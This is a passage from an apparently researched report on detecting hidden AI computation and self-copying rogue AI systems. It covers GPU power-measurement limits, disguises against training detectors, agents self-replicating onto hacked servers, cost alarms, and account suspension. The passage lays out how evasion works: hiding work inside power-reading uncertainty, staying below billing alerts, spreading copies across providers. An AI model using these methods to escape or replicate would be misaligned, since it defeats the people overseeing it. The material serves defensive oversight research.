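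Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation could still escape such a check. Some can escape because operations use different amounts of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers whose bits kept flipping used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an operation on 8-bit zeros used 0.79. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which the researchers assume an inspector can confirm for the declared work. But even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because circuits use energy when bits flip and multiplying zeros flips very few.

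An operator can exploit this by running the declared work on numbers that use little energy and spending the rest on hidden work. The total then looks like that of an honest operator whose numbers happened to use more energy. The calculation needs these quantities:

- F, the largest number of declared-format operations that the card can do per second;
- h, the declared utilisation, meaning the share of F that the declared work uses;
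- r_low and r_high, the least and most energy that a declared operation might use;
- r_hidden, the least energy that a hidden operation might use;
- ΔP, the uncertainty in the card's overhead, which is the power it draws apart from the operations themselves;
- γ, the number of hidden operations that the card can do in the time of one declared operation.

The declared work consists of hF operations per second. Its power could be anywhere between r_low × hF and r_high × hF, and the overhead could vary by a further ΔP. A cheating operator can use the whole of this uncertainty:

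spare power = (r_high − r_low) × hF + ΔP

Dividing the spare power by r_hidden gives the number of hidden operations per second. Dividing again by F expresses them as a share of the card's declared-format capacity:

energy limit = [(r_high − r_low) × h + ΔP / F] / r_hidden

The card also needs time for the hidden work, and the declared work leaves only a share 1 − h of it free:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

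Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies.

For the A100, F is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, ΔP is 41.2 watts and r_hidden is 0.51 picojoules for 8-bit operations. The card can do 8-bit operations twice as fast, so γ is 2. Suppose the declared work uses half the card's capacity, or 156 trillion operations per second. A trillion operations at 1 picojoule each use 1 joule, which makes the arithmetic simple:

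1. The declared work uses between 1.10 × 156 = 172 watts and 2.19 × 156 = 342 watts, a difference of 170 watts.
2. The uncertain overhead adds 41 watts, so the spare power is 211 watts.
3. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 211 watts pays for about 414 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.33 times F.
4. The free half of the card's time allows 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 times F.

The capacity limit is smaller, so the answer is 1.00. A card that is supposedly half busy could do 312 trillion hidden operations per second, twice as many as it declared, and the power reading would not rule this out.

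As the declared utilisation rises, the energy limit goes up, because more declared work provides more cover for hidden work, while the capacity limit goes down. The two limits are equal at a declared utilisation of 42%, where the hidden work can reach 1.16 times F. It can exceed F because 8-bit operations take half as long as 16-bit ones. If the inspector could assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66 times F. The team considers 16-bit numbers much more likely for training a frontier model.

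These figures assume that the operator can minimise the energy use of everything at once, which may be impossible, so the team also built an actual cheating schedule. An honest run did a fixed amount of declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then idled until ten seconds had passed. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy, and filled the time with hidden 8-bit work until its total energy use passed as honest. At a declared utilisation of 21.6%, the hidden work reached 0.41 times F, nearly twice the declared work. The formula allows 0.72 times F at that utilisation, so the true limit there lies between the two.

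More information about the card and the hidden work reduces the worst case:

| What the inspector knows or assumes, cumulatively | Worst case, as a multiple of F |
|---|---|
| The declared work uses 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, measured by repeating it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as a realistic 8-bit language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a card in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

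The biggest improvement depends on inspectors observing a card's clock without trusting the operator, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to do this. The clock matters because the energy a card uses per operation changes with its clock speed and voltage. If inspectors can't observe the clock, repeating the declared work hardly helps, and the worst case stays at about 1.

The figure of 0.51 picojoules is the energy used to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Operations in a realistic language-model layer each used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare power can run at most about a fifth as many. An operator who wants useful results therefore probably has less room than the headline figure of 1.16 suggests, but the team measured only two versions of one layer and can't rule out a method that uses less energy.

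Even a share of 0.059 could matter at scale. If it applied to each of 10,000 cards, the hidden work would equal the full output of 590 of them. The team didn't extend its calculation to whole data centres, and it took its energy readings from the card's own counter. An external meter would also include the energy used by power conversion and cooling, which would add uncertainty.

Total electricity use is much more informative where there should be hardly any computing. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100 processors with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American households. In 2018 a utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes by looking for sustained high consumption. But Parshall concludes that grid data would not directly reveal the 16 processors if they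 shared an electricity meter with a much larger business. A rogue AI system inside a busy data centre would be similarly hard to detect.

### Recognising the kind of work

A cheating operator can defeat a check on the total by keeping one number within an acceptable range, and has several ways to adjust that number. Recognising the kind of work depends instead on the order and timing of events. A brief dip in the current barely changes the total, but it can show that an optimiser update took place, and the operator can't simply offset it elsewhere in the recording. Because the update is part of the training, shortening, splitting or hiding it tends to slow the training down.

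The same reasoning applies to a meter that covers a whole building, which is unlikely to show any single card's optimiser update. During each one-second cycle of a large training run, power falls by around 30% while the cards exchange results. The cards work in step, so their dips add up, whereas unrelated fluctuations partly cancel. A single A100 has no other card to exchange results with, and its draw of about 370 watts changed by only a few watts over the cycle.

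*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that follows this rhythm. It divides a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, with some drift allowed because real training speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training when the meter took at least two readings a second, with a false positive rate of 1% per recording.

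The most effective disguise tested was randomly varying how much data the cards process before each exchange. It hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, a test that combined all the recordings still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The disguise didn't slow the cards, but it made learning less efficient. In a trial, a 30-million-parameter model trained with the disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

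These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the simulated inference has not been checked against a real data centre. Some permitted work, such as a large batch of inference that repeats at regular intervals, could also set off the detector. An operator could try to hide training by installing a battery that charges during every exchange and discharges during every burst of computing, to keep the building's power draw flat. The inspector could then measure the power flowing in and out of the battery, because that flow would have to follow the rhythm of the training.

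Recognising the kind of work helps less where some training is permitted. If a company is allowed to fine-tune small models but not to train a large one, the detector could detect the rhythm of both. The inspector would still need to know how large each run was, which brings back the problem of measuring amounts.

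## Finding a self-copying AI system among legitimate AI workloads

A cloud provider can use a reliable detector to identify machines that are training or running AI models, but thousands of customers rent machines for that purpose. A rogue AI system that copied itself from machine to machine would be hard to distinguish from these customers' workloads, because each copy would spend most of its time on ordinary inference.

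### What a copy needs from its host

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an AI model deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights, a server program that runs them, and a harness, which is software that lets the model issue commands and read the results.

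*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this on machines they have no permission to use. In each run, the researchers gave an agent a written instruction and the address of a server they had deliberately made vulnerable. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its software to the server, and start the model there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

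| Model controlling the agent | Hardware that the copy needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4, installing Qwen | Two H100s | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen | Two H100s | 29 of 36 (81%) |

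Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so their results show how well they can install a different model on a stranger's machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. But success rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while a model released nine months later succeeded in 81%, and more capable models have come out since.

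The team also tested a chain of copies, starting with Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The conditions were easy because each server had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences and suitable graphics processors. Few servers reachable from the internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues expect finding vulnerable ones to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The researchers also told the agents to make copies, so the experiment measured only their ability to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers cite, had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025.

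A host could notice the weights arriving. They take up about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model tested, and transferring them at one gigabit per second would take about 16 minutes. The host might also notice a new model server, a change in GPU load, or scans of other machines. But AI developers move large models and start servers all the time. The agents also used several transfer tools and arranged the files differently from run to run, so they left no fixed signature. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as any developer might.

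### What a cost alarm would miss

An A100 rents for $1–2 an hour, so running one copy of a smaller model on it would cost $24–48 a day. Two H100s cost $5–8 an hour, or $120–192 a day. Both amounts are below the $200 threshold in Google's example alert settings. An account could run at least four copies, on one A100 each, before the extra cost passed that threshold. If the customer normally spent $50,000 a day and the alarm required a 20% increase, more than 200 of these single-A100 copies could run without triggering it.

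Charles Parks's mining cost about $14,000 a day, as much as running roughly 290 single-card copies at the higher price. The worst days of LLMjacking, with charges above $100,000, would be enough for more than 2,000 copies, though a system that only needed to keep running could do so with one.

Alarms that don't depend on the amount spent would work better. For example, an account's first graphics processor rental deserves attention even at $24 a day.

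### Rented machines, hacked machines and commercial models

A system that rents its own machine needs an account, a way to pay and a steady supply of money. If it pays on time, no customer receives an unexpected cloud bill, so the provider's best evidence is who is behind the account and where the payments come from. If the system used a stolen card, the card's owner would eventually complain, but nobody would have reason to complain if it spent money it had earned.

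On a hacked machine, the bill may not change either, but the copy takes up memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights fills 54 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte A100, so the owner's AI jobs may start to fail for lack of memory.

A system can also avoid copying any weights by sending its requests to a commercial model. Its harness can run on a cheap computer with no graphics processor, where processor counters and power measurements would show almost nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens a day, costing about $75. That would add little to the bill of a company that already uses the same model heavily.

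The company hosting the model is much better placed to notice a self-copying system, since it processes every prompt and can close the account. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four companies that offer hosted models and found that all of them link requests to customer accounts, though in varying detail. On Google's service, customers have to turn on data access logs separately. If the system used a stolen key, the records would point to the key's owner.

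### The authorisation problem

A provider that recognises mining on a rented machine has usually found abuse. But customers rent AI chips mainly for training and inference, so recognising those workloads does little to distinguish a rogue system from legitimate customers.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 jobs running on graphics processors. Of these, 30,000 are legitimate training, 3 are rogue training, and the other 69,997 are inference or non-AI work. The provider uses a classifier with the rates that Rahman and Tajdari reported for theirs, 98.9% detection and 3.06% false positives, and makes one decision per job:

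- legitimate training flagged: 30,000 × 0.989 = 29,670
- rogue training flagged: 3 × 0.989 ≈ 3
- other work flagged: 69,997 × 0.0306 ≈ 2,142

The classifier flags about 31,800 jobs, and roughly 1 alarm in 10,700 is rogue.

Improving the classifier would hardly help. A perfect classifier would flag all 30,003 training jobs and nothing else, and only 1 in 10,001 of those alarms would involve a rogue job. In mining detection, a lower false positive rate can turn a nearly useless alarm into a good one. Here, most alarms already identify the workload correctly, but the provider lacks information about who approved it.

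A record of the work customers declare in advance could supply some of that information. Suppose it covers 99% of legitimate training, and the provider dismisses every alarm that matches a declaration. For each remaining alarm, the provider could check the account holder's identity and payment history, and keep the alarm only if the account fails. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 2% for innocent customers.

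| Alarms that remain | Innocent | Rogue | Share that is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 31,812 | 3 | 1 in 10,700 |
| After dismissing declared training | 2,439 | 3 | 1 in 820 |
| After dismissing accounts that pass the check | 49 | 3 | 1 in 17 |

After the first check, most of the remaining alarms are the classifier's mistakes about other work, so its false positive rate matters again. Cutting that rate from 3.06% to 0.1% would improve the middle row from 1 in 820 to about 1 in 125.

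All of this assumes that the rogue jobs have no matching declaration and come from suspicious accounts. A system that hijacked an established AI company's account could pass both checks, and so could an agent working inside its own developer's cluster, as ROME was. The provider would then dismiss the alarms that the rogue jobs triggered. The example also covers only rogue training. The copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues only ran inference, which a training detector should ignore.

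Declarations are more useful if somebody checks them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that operators attach a statement to each workload when they load it, saying whether it is training or inference and where the weights and data will be. Software on the machine would compare the statement with the code or the running data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather evidence that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It does not address undeclared hardware, which would include a stranger's hacked server running a self-copying system.

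Approval can also expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that an organisation deployed legitimately and believes it has shut down, but whose copies keep running and using resources. A record of approved work would therefore need end dates, or such a copy would still match an outdated entry.

### Harmless programs that behave like agents

Companies face a smaller version of the authorisation problem when employees use unapproved AI tools, a practice known as shadow AI. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that behaviour alone cannot identify such tools. If an agent that contacts a language model and runs commands is pointed at an ordinary web service instead, it becomes an automation script with the same behaviour, which they call the agent's behavioural twin. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both programs the same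 way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

The researchers tested this on one Windows laptop and repeated the whole test five times. The test included 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not full agents, and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were twins, and most of the others were routine development tasks.

One simple rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. It caught 9 of the 12 agents but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads. A broader rule, which covered programs of any kind, caught 10 agents and also flagged 4 harmless workloads. Both rules flagged all three twins and the installation of an ordinary software package.

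Canale and Soulis built a detector that also identifies the service at the other end of the connection. It caught each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it caught two of them in only three runs out of five. It flagged none of the harmless workloads. But the researchers had corrected earlier versions after seeing the errors those versions made on the same test, and with so few cases, the detector's precision could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 100%. The synthetic agents also used invalid keys, so no model answered them.

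Further tests exposed larger gaps. The detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay server, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine. When an agent connected only intermittently, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

A cloud provider looking for a self-copying system would have a harder job. In the laptop test, an agent and its twin contacted different services, but a rogue copy of Qwen and an engineer's copy could have the same weights, server software and power readings. Canale and Soulis call authorisation "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour", and here even identifying the software would not help. The provider would have to know who started it and whether they had permission.

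### What security specialists would watch

Bollinger and colleagues, working with the research organisation Arcadia Impact, asked how outsiders might detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers and people who investigate weapons programmes or human rights abuses from public information. From the interviews and the literature, they compiled and rated 12 traces. These are the ones most relevant here:

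| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Published transcripts in which an AI system misbehaves | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low, or high with regulators' access | High |
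| Activity around the clock or at inhuman speed | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested on a real case, because no real case has been confirmed. Copies on other machines would be the most direct evidence of self-replication, but most of the records that could reveal them belong to cloud providers, so outsiders can do little without a regulator's help.

The study's strongest case is for monitoring traffic to model providers. According to one interviewee, a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors, and some need 72 or more. Only a few companies run such models at scale, and an agent that depends on one has to send every step of its reasoning to those companies. The interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

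So many legitimate programs now contact the same addresses, however, that traffic alone is weak evidence. According to the study, only unusual volume or timing would stand out. A relay can also hide the destination, as the laptop test showed, and a system that carries its own weights need not contact a model provider at all. Some interviewees doubted that small local models were capable enough to matter, but Air and colleagues had already shown a model on a single A100 copying itself as often as GPT-5.4 installed a copy of Qwen, though only on easy targets. Watching traffic to model providers therefore works well mainly for finding agents that depend on a commercial model.

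Several interviewees also doubted that anomaly detection would work. A security engineer who had spent years on automatic detection of odd server behaviour said "we never really succeeded at that", and that hand-written signatures had worked better. A software engineer thought looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile, and recommended treating agents like human intruders.

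Another interviewee, an experienced investigator, found the comparison with human intruders "more restrictive than helpful". Human groups have budgets, legal worries, political aims and limited staff, which help analysts guess what they will do next. Analysts would have no such background on a rogue AI system. It might also acquire in hours the resources that take a human campaign weeks to gather.

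The comparison fails for a different reason when the organisation itself deployed the system. Nobody broke in, everyone knows which system is acting, and the victim is also the operator. Investigators have to judge whether the system is still doing what the organisation wants, which they can't determine from a list of intrusions.

These differences matter most for guessing a system's intentions and less for detecting stolen computing, because a copy needs memory and electricity whatever its aims are. Some supposedly distinctive signs of AI are also doubtful. An interviewee expected a rogue agent to keep other intruders out by repairing the flaw it had used, and the study suggests that human intruders have no direct equivalent. But the people behind the ComfyUI malware had already reserved graphics cards to keep out rival thieves.

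### Checking identity, payment and workload together

In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of how a provider could combine these kinds of evidence. The provider would list the types of cluster that can train a frontier model, record examples of work on each, and develop a classifier or a set of thresholds. It would then verify the identity of every customer who used such a cluster and ask what the cluster was for. The provider would check the answer with the classifier or thresholds, and staff would investigate doubtful cases. For risky customers, the provider could check who ultimately owned the company, as banks do.

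Such a check would require a rogue system to fake a believable source of money and a purpose that matches its workload, as well as a name.

Later proposals add detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to log large-scale use under a verified identity and to refuse such use to anyone unverified. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers add up each customer's computing:

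operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

They would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors.

These schemes would overlook a small self-copying system because they are designed to find very large users. An A100 GPU running at full speed for a year would do about 10²² operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten thousand times as many. Heim and colleagues deliberately exclude small customers. A threshold low enough to cover one copy would also cover students and start-ups that rent a single GPU.

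A self-copying system can also divide its work among providers more easily than a company training a large model can. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep a next-generation training run below the reporting level, and that splitting the run this way would be slow and hard to conceal. The system's copies do not need fast connections to one another, so each can use a different provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work among others. Providers could counter this by comparing records, but those records contain commercial secrets, and cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust problems.

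The scheme also raises privacy concerns because the provider would hold identity documents alongside detailed records of use, even though the proposed classifier would not read customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues expect fewer legal difficulties for frontier developers because European privacy law mainly protects individuals. This would no longer help if the scheme covered everyone who rented one card.

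Encrypted computing, which already blocks Google's memory scanner, would also hide a customer's model from the provider. The provider would still know which hardware the customer rented, for how long, and who paid. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove which model was running without revealing anything else, and a provider could require that proof from its customers. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

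Uncooperative hosts may be the hardest problem. A country could attract business by requiring fewer checks. A developer that owns its data centre would be checking itself, and might prefer not to report an embarrassing discovery. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspections in such cases. The owner of a hacked server is not part of any oversight scheme and may not know that the copy exists.

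### Suspending a system that can move

Heim and colleagues rate suspending an account as "highly feasible" because providers already do it. They mention an AI system that spreads like a computer worm as something a provider might disable. But they say providers cannot block a particular model without examining customers' code or data. A provider that found one copy could therefore close that account but might be unable to search other customers' accounts for the same model.

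Suspending every flagged account is unrealistic. Under the rule for suspending suspected miners, if 1 in 10,700 alarms is a rogue job, suspension does less harm on average only when leaving a rogue system running is over 10,000 times as harmful as cutting off an innocent customer. That threshold falls to 16 times if 1 in 17 alarms is a rogue job. A provider could also slow a suspicious job or ask the customer for an explanation first, though either step might alert the system.

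There is a reasonable case that fixed detectors and suspensions would be enough, even if they missed many copies. On average, each copy leaves behind

successors = successful copies per day × days until removal

If this number stays below one, the population shrinks. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A copy that survives for 10 days has to reproduce only once to replace itself. If hosts removed copies within a day, each copy would have to reproduce daily, using new victims or new identities each time, and every attempt could expose it. Suitable machines are also limited. The ComfyUI attacker's scanner confirmed as vulnerable only about a third of the servers it found, and many of those may have lacked a GPU with enough memory for a capable model.

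The opposing case is that a self-copying system could spread quickly and adapt. In the experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy could make another each hour, one would become more than 1,000 in ten hours. The shortage of suitable servers would slow this down, but a 10-day response would still leave plenty of time for copying. Even if only one copy survived, it could start spreading again and change its behaviour to avoid a fixed detector. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier often missed new disguises until they retrained it.

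Air and colleagues conclude that a spreading population would have "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly notes that no organisation has the authority to order a shutdown on everybody's machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that a released system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult to stop if it were also catastrophically dangerous. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND of desperate measures, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

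The two sides are partly imagining different systems. The models that Air and colleagues tested depended on poorly protected servers with expensive graphics cards, so ordinary security and prompt suspension would probably contain them. These measures would be much less likely to contain a system that could break into well-defended machines or earn money under convincing identities. Suspending either kind of system would achieve more if the provider passed the system's payment details, network addresses and other traces to competitors before the next copy opened an account with one of them. Reports filed twice a year would be far too slow for that.
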